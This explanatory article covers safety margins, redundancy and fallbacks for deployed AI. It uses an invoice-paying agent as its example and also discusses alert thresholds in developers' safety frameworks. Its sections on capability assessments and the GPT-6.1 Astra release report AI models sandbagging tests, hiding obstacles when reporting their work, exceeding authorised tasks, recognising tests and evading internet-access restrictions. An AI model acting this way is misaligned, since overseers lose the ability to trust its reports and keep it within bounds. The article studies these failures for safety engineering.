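# Safety margins, redundancy and fallbacks for deployed AI systems

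## What margins, redundancy and fallbacks are

Safety margins, redundancy and fallbacks protect a system against conditions its designers did not test or foresee. They come from older branches of engineering. Builders make a bridge stronger than the traffic requires, aircraft makers fit more engines than flight needs, and railways fit a handle that stops the train when the driver lets go. Researchers have tried to apply the same methods to AI since at least 2016.

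The definitions in this section use the example of a company whose AI agent pays its invoices. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that it can act as well as write. This one reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and tells the bank to pay.

A safety margin is the gap people deliberately leave between how they use a system and the point where they expect it to become unsafe. Suppose a company tests an AI agent that pays invoices and finds it reliable up to €50,000 but less reliable above that. If the company caps the invoices the agent can pay at €10,000 each, the margin is €40,000. The cap is also part of the agent's operating domain, the set of conditions in which the company has approved it to run.

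Redundancy means having more than one component or safeguard able to do the same protective job. For example, the company might have a second copy of the model check every payment before it goes out, though two copies of one model may well misread the same invoice in the same way. Diversity is redundancy whose parts differ in design, data or supplier, so that one fault is less likely to defeat them all. The company could add diversity with a few lines of ordinary code that compare the bank account number with a register of suppliers. The nuclear industry has long distinguished the two ideas. In the *Glossary of terms* that accompanies the draft 2026 safety principles of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, redundant parts may be "identical or diverse", and diversity is meant to make common-cause failure less likely, where several components fail through a single event or cause. Engineers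 use the term defence in depth for safeguards placed in succession, each there to catch what the one before it missed. For the invoices, that could mean the register check, then a clerk's signature, then the bank's own fraud screening.

A fallback is the safer or simpler mode that a system switches to when its normal mode is no longer trustworthy. For example, an agent that pays invoices might stop paying them and put them in a queue for a clerk. Suppliers wait longer for their money, but it does not go to the wrong account. Reversal means undoing an action, such as by recalling a payment, or undoing a deployment, such as by restoring last month's version of the model. Restoring the old model does not bring back money that the new one has sent to a thief. In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users first and widens access only if nothing goes wrong, which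 limits how much anyone may later have to reverse.

### Three kinds of unforeseen condition

Sometimes a quantity that everybody knew about goes beyond its expected range. The company planned for forty invoices a day and gets four hundred at the end of the year, or an invoice arrives for ten times the usual sum. Margins suit this case well, but it is hard to know how far out the extremes are. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006), a philosopher's account of engineering practice, describes a problem called distribution arbitrariness, in which test data on a material's strength often fit two different statistical curves about equally well. The curves agree in the middle but can differ enormously at the ends, where structures break. Engineers therefore often prefer a generous reserve to a calculated probability. A second safeguard, such as a clerk who looks at any unusually large sum, also helps, as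 does a fallback that starts when the daily count passes a limit.

The company knows that criminals send forged invoices with altered bank details, but not how many will come. Decision theorists reserve "risk" for cases with known probabilities, such as roulette, and call the rest "uncertainty", which includes known hazards of unknown frequency like this one. A second safeguard, here the register check, is valuable because it stops a forged account number however common forgeries are. The €10,000 cap does less, since it limits the loss from each forgery but not the number of forgeries. A fallback helps only if something reveals the forgery.

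A system can also meet conditions that nobody thought of. In 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash near Jakarta and lost all four engines, which restarted only after the aircraft had descended out of the cloud. A 747 can fly on one engine, so having four protected it well against a breakdown, but not against ash that reached all of them together.

A margin can help against such a surprise, though partly by luck. The standard accounts that Hansson summarises list five sources of failure that a safety factor should cover: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, imperfect theory, possibly unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Extra steel protects against an unknown mechanism if that mechanism adds load or reduces strength. A second safeguard helps if the new condition happens not to affect it, which is why diversity is useful. Fallbacks are perhaps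 the most likely to help, because a symptom can trigger them even when nobody knows the cause. A boiler's safety valve, for example, opens at high pressure, whatever raised the pressure. But without a symptom, no fallback starts. If the agent pays the wrong account while every indicator looks normal, the company finds out only when a supplier complains, and by then it can only try to reverse the payment.

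### Strength divided by load

In structural engineering the margin has a number, the safety factor:

safety factor = strength ÷ load

A structure's safety factor is its strength, meaning the greatest load it can bear without failing, divided by the greatest load its designers expect it to meet. A cable that breaks at 80 tonnes and will carry at most 40 has a safety factor of 2. Its "safety margin" is strictly the difference, 40 tonnes, but in wider usage "margin" can mean either the difference or the ratio.

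The number is useful because it covers several mistakes at once. Suppose the steel is 30% weaker than ordered, so the cable breaks at 56 tonnes, and the traffic is 25% heavier than forecast, so the load is 50 tonnes. The cable still holds. If the traffic were 50% heavier than forecast, the load would be 60 tonnes and the cable would snap. Engineers don't need to predict which errors will occur, but they do need to estimate how large the errors could be together.

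The German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a safety factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a set of proposals for general-purpose AI, gives factors of 4 or more for fasteners on critical structures. It adds that where such a large factor is impractical, more frequent inspection and tighter process controls can partly compensate. Engineers may also set separate factors for different failure mechanisms, such as permanent bending and fatigue, because a part that withstands one may not withstand the other.

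*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) points out that lifts, aircraft and electric circuits all have safety factors, and proposes similar reserves for systems built on language models. One example is a margin in the choice of training data for chatbots, to reduce the risk of copyright violations and poisoned data. That is sensible, but such a margin can't be expressed as a ratio of strength to load.

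### Why deployed AI has no comparable load or strength

The load on the invoice agent is hard to define. It could be the sum of money or the number of payments an hour. Limits on both are worth having, but they mostly limit what an error costs and do little to reduce how often errors happen. To reduce errors with a margin, the company would need a scale of invoice difficulty on which success at one point guarantees success at every easier point. Load on a cable works this way, since a cable that has just held 80 tonnes will hold 40. But an agent that handles a thirty-page invoice in Portuguese may still get a one-line invoice wrong because of odd wording.

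Part of the reason is that a model's behaviour can change abruptly with its input. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on building products with machine learning, describes a model that recognises a stop sign until the sign is slightly rotated, and an attack in which a few stickers made a stop sign register as a speed limit. Researchers would like a model f to give the same output for every input x′ within a small distance ε of x, so that f(x) = f(x′). No useful classifier does this for every x, because some inputs always lie next to a boundary between two answers. Somebody also has to choose how to measure distance. Rotation, fog and stickers each need their own measure, and the right one for the wording of an invoice is not obvious.

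The best recent measurements for agents support this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, turning off the adjustable randomness where the provider allowed it, and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, while one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models. The researchers also made tools fail on purpose and reworded the instructions. Most models coped well with the broken tools, but their sensitivity to rewording varied considerably.

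Overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of new models, although the newest models broke rules much less often than their predecessors. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which is a concern for a company that needs its invoices paid. The customer-service results rest on 26 tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues used a single software set-up around the models for each benchmark, so the figures are better evidence that the unevenness exists than of how large it would be in a real deployment.

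Copies of an AI model pose a separate difficulty because they share every weight, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the others, even if their behaviour varies somewhat from run to run. Cables from one factory differ slightly, and an engineer can test a sample to estimate how much the rest will vary. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) contrasts the random failures of hardware with the systematic failures of software. Engineers routinely measure failure rates for hardware components, but for software they rely on increasingly rigorous development methods. If five hundred companies use the same AI agent and a popular accounting package changes its invoice template, they may all start paying the wrong amounts in the same week, and nobody could have predicted that from last year's average failure rate.

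AI systems also change after release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes that aircraft software stays frozen after certification, while developers continue to fine-tune and retrain AI systems and connect them to new tools. The system's surroundings also change, as when the company migrates its database or the bank alters its payment interface. Bridges age and traffic grows too, but corrosion is slow enough for inspectors to track. A margin that the company measured in March may not hold in June if the supplier has since replaced the model.

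### Four principles, and their translation to machine learning

Safety engineers had many methods besides the safety factor. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into four categories.

- Inherently safe design removes the hazard instead of controlling it. An airship without hydrogen cannot have a hydrogen fire. The invoice agent would come close if it could only draft payments and had no access to the bank.
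- Safety reserves are the factors and margins already described, such as the €10,000 cap.
- Safe fail means that a system remains safe when it fails at its job, as with fuses and the dead man's handle on a train. The clerk's queue belongs here.
- Procedural safeguards lie outside the core design: audits, training, posted warnings.

This list has no separate category for multiple independent barriers, although the list Hansson gave two years earlier did, so it is somewhat unclear where redundancy belongs.

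Möller and Hansson hold that the distinction between risk and uncertainty explains much of the form these methods take. In Hansson's example, a shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and analysts put the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life saved. Hansson argues that a good engineer fits the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. The argument seems right, but it sets no limit on precautions and would support a second set of lifeboats nearly as well as the first. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) give calculation a larger role. They hold that probabilities are good for setting priorities and comparing measures, while safety factors remain indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

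In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) looked for a counterpart to each of the four categories. He started from the fact that models are usually trained to minimise their average error on past examples. Safety, as he defines it, requires reducing uncertainty as well as expected harm, and minimising average error leaves several uncertainties unaddressed. The examples may come from a different population than the cases the model will be used on, and they may not include rare combinations. A model that makes only a few decisions can also do much worse on them than its long-run average.

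For inherently safe design, he proposed using models that people can interpret and excluding features with no causal bearing on the outcome, so that quirks of the training data cannot drive the decisions. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), which covers the same four strategies at greater length, argues that explaining a complex model after the fact does not make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule the model actually uses.

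His version of the safety reserve is the most mathematical. Let θ stand for whatever is unknown about future cases, R(h, θ) for the expected error of a model h if θ holds, and R*(θ) for the lowest error achievable by someone who knew θ. The designer chooses h to minimise the worst value of R(h, θ) ÷ R*(θ), or of the difference between them, rather than the average error. Suppose the best achievable error is 2% on domestic invoices and 4% on foreign ones. Model A's error rates are 2% and 12%, and model B's are 3% and 6%. If 95% of invoices are domestic, A has the better average, 2.5% against 3.15%. But A's worst ratio is 3 and B's is 1.5, so a designer following this rule chooses B, without needing to know how many invoices will be foreign. The rule protects only against the values of θ that the designer considered, so it doesn't cover a kind of invoice that nobody imagined.

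Safe fail became the reject option, in which a model that lacks confidence declines to answer and a person decides. Varshney warned that models usually measure confidence by distance from the boundary between two answers. That distance means very little in regions with no training examples, so a model can be wrong there with high confidence. He would always send rare combinations to a person. For procedural safeguards, he suggested interfaces that guide and warn non-specialists, and open code and data for public audit.

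Some of these strategies have translated to machine learning better than others. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adopted all four, judged inherently safe AI to be far off, and described the safety margin as the difference between a model's performance in training and its performance in the open world. Developers want to reduce that difference, unlike a bridge's safety margin, which engineers want to keep.

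### Where people disagree

People who deploy AI systems disagree about which of these protections to rely on. Some want to find out by testing where a system becomes dangerous and set an alert threshold, a test result at which the developer must act, well short of that point. But it may not be possible to size such a margin for conditions that nobody has tested. Others rely on several different safeguards, which help much less if different AI models tend to fail together. How often they do has to be measured. Advocates of fallbacks and reversal assume that some failures will get through. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past disasters, argues that bad events must be "survivable transitions of entire systems". Fallbacks may not hold, though, when many deployments fail at once and all need the same few clerks. Still others think that a simpler system in a narrower job would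 make much of this protection unnecessary. Any added protection may also make people careless. Hansson notes that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later.

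## The case for a measured buffer

People who favour a measured buffer want developers to state the level at which a system becomes dangerous, estimate how far off their tests could be, and stop short of the danger level by at least that much. The company with the invoice agent might decide that getting 1% of payments wrong would be intolerable. If it thinks the agent's error rate could be half a percentage point higher at work than in testing, it should use the agent only on kinds of invoice where the tested error rate is 0.5% or lower.

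The best argument for this method is that a developer who waits until a test shows danger will often be late, because a low score on a test of dangerous abilities can easily mislead. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives several reasons: the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, the model may have refused to answer, or it may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Chance also affects every score. Scores can be too high as well, for instance when test questions have leaked into the training data. But a developer who relies on a misleadingly low score may have no safeguards ready when the danger becomes clear, and it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

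Setting a threshold in advance also makes self-deception harder. A team three weeks from a launch has a strong incentive to interpret an ambiguous result favorably. If the team wrote the threshold down six months earlier and a result crosses it, the team has to stop the launch or change the threshold in front of colleagues and perhaps a regulator.

The other protections also need thresholds. Somebody has to decide which symptom starts a fallback, how many complaints end a staged release, and how capable a model must be before it needs a second safeguard. The people who set these thresholds face the same doubts about their tests.

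### Margins in operation

A company can keep a margin in daily use by approving a system for a narrower range of work than its developers tested. The €10,000 cap on the invoice agent does this for amounts, and the company could do the same for languages and suppliers. It might test the agent in six languages and on suppliers of every kind, then approve it only for the three languages with the best results and for suppliers the company has paid before. If an English invoice then arrives with a Portuguese annex, the agent is outside its operating domain but still working in a language in which it was tested. Ordinary code should check the amount, the language and the supplier number, because the agent could misjudge whether an invoice belongs to its domain. The clerk handles everything outside the domain, including many invoices that the agent would have paid correctly.

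The company can also set a confidence cut-off below which the agent declines to act, which is a numerical version of Varshney's reject option. To choose the cut-off, the company runs the agent on past invoices that were not in the model's training data and for which the company knows the right payment. It records the agent's confidence on each invoice and whether the agent was right. It can then count, for each possible cut-off, how many invoices would have gone to the clerk and how many wrong payments the agent would still have made.

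The table gives invented results for 1,000 invoices. A check by the clerk costs €4 and catches every error, and a wrong payment costs €400 on average.

| Cut-off | Invoices sent to the clerk | Wrong payments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | €12,000 |
| 0.90 | 120 | 9 | €4,080 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 2 | €2,000 |
| 0.999 | 600 | 1 | €2,800 |

The cheapest of these cut-offs is 0.99, and a short calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, L the cost of a wrong payment and c the cost of a refusal. Acting costs (1 − p) × L on average, and refusing costs c. The agent should therefore act only when

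p ≥ 1 − c ÷ L

which here is 1 − 4 ÷ 400, or 0.99. If a wrong payment cost €4,000, the cut-off would rise to 0.999.

This cut-off is only the break-even point, and it assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate. If payments with a stated confidence of 0.99 are right only 97% of the time, the agent will act on many invoices that it should have refused. A company that suspects this can add a margin by raising the cut-off to 0.999, which costs another €800 per thousand invoices in the table.

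Most refusals are unnecessary. At a cut-off of 0.99, the clerk checks 300 invoices, of which the agent would have got 28 wrong, so the company pays for nearly ten needless checks for each error it prevents. If the confidence figures are sound, the next step up adds 300 checks and prevents only one more error. Refusals also fall unevenly, so a small foreign supplier with an unusual invoice format may wait for the clerk every month while a large domestic one never does. In other work a refusal does far more harm than a €4 expense, as when a system leaves a scan for a doctor to read and the patient waits another week.

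A cut-off works best in a narrow operating domain because, as Varshney warned, a model's confidence means little on inputs unlike its training examples. A cut-off is also harder to apply to language-model agents, which work in many steps and often give no single trustworthy confidence figure. The company could run the agent five times on each invoice and let it pay only if all five runs agree. This takes five times as much computing, and all five runs can still misread the invoice in the same way.

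### Alert thresholds before release

Developers of the most capable models apply similar reasoning before release. They usually define the danger level as a capability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) has the most explicit buffer among the large developers' policies discussed here. It defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For each level, Google uses test results, expert assessments and other information to set an alert threshold, which is meant to warn it if a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. Google calls the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level a safety buffer.

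The buffer therefore has to cover progress between assessments. Google also tries to test models with the tools and computing power that people will probably add later. It calls for conservative testing because outsiders may work much harder to draw out a model's abilities than its own testers did. AI research is a partial exception. Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into that area than it does, so it may also use evidence of how much its models are speeding up its own work.

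When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Reaching the threshold does not stop a release. If the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. Google may also adjust thresholds, or test more often, when progress is so fast that the buffer is no longer adequate. An engineer might also revise a bridge's load limit after a better survey, but a threshold that a company can raise after a model has reached it restrains the company less than a fixed one would. Google's description of the buffer gives no figure that outsiders could use to judge such a change.

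The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the final Code applies to providers of the most advanced models. Under Measure 4.1, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk for the main dangers, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must then judge whether each risk is acceptable "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to be appropriate for the risk and take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

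- the sources of the risk, for example because the model's capabilities improve after the assessment;
- the assessment, for example because testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities or because similar assessments were inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards, for example because someone circumvents or disables them.

Google covers the failure of safeguards too, but in a separate assessment of the risk that remains once they are in place.

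Measure 4.1 does not specify how large the margin must be, but signatories must explain their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. For their most capable models, they must generally update that report at least every six months, so six months seems a natural period for the margin to cover. Under Measure 4.2, they may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. They must also act if they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, by restricting or withdrawing the model if necessary, which amounts to a margin in time as well as in capability.

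OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the rules from version 2 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), its comparison of twelve companies' policies. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. High gives some warning of Critical, but OpenAI defines each threshold by the kind of harm it makes possible, not by the distance between them. The uncertainty OpenAI addresses in the quoted rules is weak elicitation, where testers fail to bring out what a model can do.

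OpenAI has acted before it was sure that a model had crossed a capability threshold. In August 2026 it had only preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It slowed the release anyway, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and in September it announced that the model had reached that level. The buffer had no numerical size, since evidence that the model "may have reached" the threshold was enough to trigger action. It also added substantial computing overhead, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, though it still used the High and Critical thresholds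 in November.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR quotes, had a similar structure, with a set of required safeguards for each capability threshold. METR also counts Anthropic among the seven companies that committed to testing for a model's full capabilities, so weak elicitation was a concern there too. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and in February 2026 it withdrew an earlier pledge to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them.

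### A worked buffer

None of the rules described above shows how to turn a list of uncertainties into a number. Suppose a developer has a test of hacking ability, scored from 0 to 100, and experts judge that a model becomes dangerous at 50. The developer makes three allowances:

- 8 points for weak elicitation;
- 10 points for better tools that people may connect to the model after release;
- 4 points for sampling error, because another set of questions would have given a somewhat different score.

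The cautious method is to add them, which gives a buffer of 8 + 10 + 4 = 22 points and an alert threshold of 50 − 22 = 28.

Adding assumes that all three errors could be at their worst together. If they are independent, that is unlikely. Suppose each allowance is so large that the real error exceeds it only one time in twenty. Three independent errors would all exceed their allowances one time in 8,000. Statisticians therefore combine independent errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root:

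√(8² + 10² + 4²) = √180 ≈ 13.4

The alert threshold is then 50 − 13.4 = 36.6, or about 37. It has moved by nearly nine points, even though the developer has not changed its estimate of any single error.

The two methods are the extremes of one formula. If a, b and c are the allowances and r is the correlation between each pair of errors, the buffer B satisfies

B² = a² + b² + c² + 2r(ab + ac + bc)

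B is 13.4 if the errors are independent (r = 0) and 22 if they rise and fall together (r = 1). A developer who chooses 37 over 28 is therefore claiming that r is close to zero, and should have evidence for that.

The claim looks doubtful for two of these errors. Weak elicitation and later improvements can both arise because nobody yet knows how to get the best out of a new model. If a team misses a good way of prompting it, outsiders have more left to find. Sampling error depends instead on which questions happened to be in the test. It is the only one of the three that a longer test reduces, though even a long test provides little information about very rare failures. If the first two errors move together and the third is independent, the buffer is √(18² + 4²) ≈ 18.4 and the alert threshold is about 32.

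The square-root method has a second weakness. It treats each error as equally likely to go either way, so that some cancel out. But weak elicitation only makes a model look less capable, and new tools rarely make it less capable. The developer should subtract the expected size of these errors in full and use the square-root method only for the uncertainty around it. If it expects 5 points from weak elicitation, give or take 3, and 6 points from new tools, give or take 4, the buffer is 11 + √(3² + 4² + 4²) ≈ 17.4. That puts the alert threshold near 33 even if the remaining errors are independent.

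However, the first two allowances may overlap. If an outsider finds a better prompt after release, the developer may have counted that gain twice, once as weak elicitation and again as a later improvement. Adding the two allowances would then make the buffer too large.

A model that scores 34 would set off the alert under every version except the simple square root. Without good evidence that the errors are independent, adding them seems the better default, at least when the alert leads only to closer testing. A false alarm then takes some weeks of expert time, while a missed one could lead to the release of a dangerous model. If crossing the line meant abandoning the model, the nine points would deserve more debate.

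### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release standard not met

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

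Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Jain described how OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. A confidence cut-off involves a similar trade-off, because a model that stops and asks whenever it is unsure will stop many times unnecessarily. Mint separates the decision to pause the release from an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training that ran on a different model got round restrictions on internet access.

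The bar may have been fairly new. OpenAI strengthened its alignment thresholds, which concern whether a model acts as people intend, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It also introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, that comes before any internal use.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. A day later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

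The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, has a page on "blocker deception". Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. Zvi sees the similar scores on the other tests as lost ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising a test. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, a buffer like the one in the worked example needs a larger allowance for what testers miss.

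The episode shows that a developer will sometimes miss a planned launch because a model falls short of a standard. It gives less support to measured buffers, because the standard concerned the model's behaviour rather than a dangerous capability, and none of the press accounts gives a figure for the standard or the model's result. Jain's "didn't quite" suggests a narrow miss. Without a published threshold and score, though, outsiders can't tell how narrow it was, or whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or OpenAI changed it.

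### Is the buffer only a judgement?

Critics object that the size of a buffer is a judgement presented as a measurement. Somebody chose the 8, the 10 and the 4 in the worked example, and the arithmetic makes the result look more exact than it is. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". If the same evidence supports a threshold of 28 or of 37, a company eager to release its model can pick 37 and claim that the choice is scientific.

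Much of this is true, but a developer with no stated buffer has to make the same judgements. A manager who decides that a model with a score of 34 is "probably fine" has also judged, without writing it down, how much the testers missed and how much new tools might add. Once the allowances are written down, a critic who thinks 10 points is too few for new tools can say so, and both sides can work out how a different figure would change the threshold.

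The better answer to the objection is that developers can check written allowances against experience. Six months after each release, a developer can retest the model with the best tools then available. Suppose its last five models gained 4, 6, 7, 9 and 15 points in that time. The allowance of 10 was too small for one of the five. To cover the worst case so far, the developer would have to raise it to 15, which lowers the added-up threshold from 28 to 23. The EU Code likewise requires a margin to reflect, among other things, the historical accuracy of similar assessments. Five models are a small sample, and a new kind of tool could produce a larger gain than any of these, but the allowance would have some evidence behind it.

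The danger level is harder to check, because finding out by experience whether 50 was right would risk a disaster. If some experts would put it at 40 and others at 60, they differ by almost as much as the whole buffer. A cautious developer would start from 40, subtract the sum of the original allowances, and set the alert at 18. Models already on the market might well score higher than that without having caused a disaster. In that case, the test would be too imprecise to decide a release, and the developer would need a better test or a different kind of protection.

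## The case for several different safeguards

A test too imprecise to base a release decision on can still be useful if other safeguards catch much of what it misses. Supporters of defence in depth apply this reasoning to all of a developer's safeguards.

Single safeguards for AI have a poor record. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, quote the *International AI Safety Report 2025*'s conclusion that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. They add that any one technique can only become so reliable, because fallible people write the safety code and the devices that run it can also fail. If the danger is a catastrophe, the tolerable failure rate is so low that a single technique is unlikely to reach it, but several imperfect techniques together might.

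For decades, nuclear engineers have tried to make normal operation reliable, installed monitoring to detect faults early, and prepared emergency plans in case those measures fail. The fuel sits in metal cladding, inside a steel pressure vessel, inside a containment building. The psychologist James Reason compared layered defenses like these to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

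AI developers now also talk about defence in depth. OpenAI lists it among the core principles in a post on its approach to safety, and Google DeepMind appeals to it in a 2025 paper that sets out protections against misuse. For a chatbot, it might mean training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and watching accounts for suspicious patterns.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

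Suppose the company with the invoice agent has three safeguards against forged account numbers: the register check, the clerk and the bank's fraud screening. Each misses 1% of forgeries. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same forgery is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. A single safeguard would have to be ten thousand times more reliable to match that.

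It would also be very hard to prove that a single safeguard was that reliable. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) calculates that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in a thousand takes about 4,600 consecutive test cases without a failure. Engineers completed a test of this kind for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. By the same calculation, one in a million would take about 4.6 million cases, and one in a hundred about 460. If the company could test three one-in-a-hundred safeguards separately and multiply their failure rates, it would need millions fewer tests.

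The multiplication is not valid if a single problem can defeat all three checks at once. For example, a thief might get a false account number into the supplier register. The register check then approves the payment, the clerk compares the invoice with the same register, and the bank, which works from the company's list of approved payees, releases the money.

Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for this, called the beta-factor model. They assume that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from a shared cause that defeats all the safeguards together, and that the rest are independent. If each of n safeguards misses a share p of cases, then

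chance that all miss = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If each of three safeguards misses 1% of forgeries (p = 1%), and 10% of those misses have a cause that defeats all three (β = 10%), then all three miss 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001 of forgeries, or one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the rate expected if their misses were independent.

| Safeguards | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 10% of misses share a cause |
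|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The second safeguard is still very valuable, but the third and fourth add almost nothing. The company would do better to address the shared cause, for example by having the clerk phone the supplier on a number from the original contract. If that reduced β to 1%, two safeguards would miss about one forgery in 5,000, a rate that no number of safeguards can match while β is 10%.

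The model is crude, because in practice one cause may defeat two safeguards and leave the third working. It also needs a value for β, which nuclear engineers can estimate from long records of equipment failures, but safeguards for AI have a much shorter history.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

A company might hope to get independence by having separate teams or suppliers build each safeguard. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, showed why this is not enough. They imagined picking two programs at random from all those that programmers might write for the same task. Let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input x. The two teams never communicate, so the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

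chance that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is what independence would give. The variance measures how much harder some inputs are than others, and it is never negative.

Suppose two programs process the same invoices, a tenth of which are hard. Each program fails on 10% of the hard invoices and none of the rest, so its overall failure rate is 1%. If their failures were independent across all invoices, both programs would fail on 0.01% of invoices. If their failures are independent only among the hard invoices, both fail on 1% of that tenth, which is 0.1% of all invoices and ten times as many. The rate is higher because when one program fails, the invoice is hard, so the other program's chance of failing on it is one in ten instead of one in a hundred.

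The two programs fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally difficult, which is implausible for almost any real task. A particular pair may fail together more or less often than the average. The formula also assumes ordinary use. If a thief discovers which invoices are hard, he will send only those, and 1% of his forgeries will get past both programs.

Shared difficulty with certain inputs can make redundancy much less effective, even when those inputs are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical set of programs that failed on average once in 5,000 inputs, where even the hardest inputs caused only a tenth of the programs to fail. They calculated that bringing the failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs voting on each answer if failures were independent, but seventeen with the shared difficulty.

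Adding voters can also make a majority vote less reliable. If 60% of programs get a certain input wrong, a majority of three will be wrong about 65% of the time and a majority of five about 68%. The company avoids this problem if any one safeguard can block a payment, because adding a safeguard then cannot let more forgeries through. But more safeguards will also block more honest suppliers. For example, three checks that each wrongly block 2% of good invoices will together block nearly 6% if their errors are independent. Critics also argue that extra safeguards can create new dangers.

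Littlewood and colleagues conclude that if two programs each fail once in a thousand times, we cannot infer that the pair fails once in a million. Someone has to measure the pair's failure rate, which removes most of the saving in tests that made multiplying the failure rates attractive. The second program is still useful, since failing on 0.1% of invoices is much better than failing on 1%. The controlled experiments that Littlewood and colleagues review also found that systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions.

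### Deliberate diversity

Eckhardt and Lee's two teams differ only by chance. A company can instead make the differences deliberate, for example by requiring different programming languages or different methods of testing. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Each method, A or B, now has its own difficulty function, and

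chance that both fail = (mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, A and B. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair then does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

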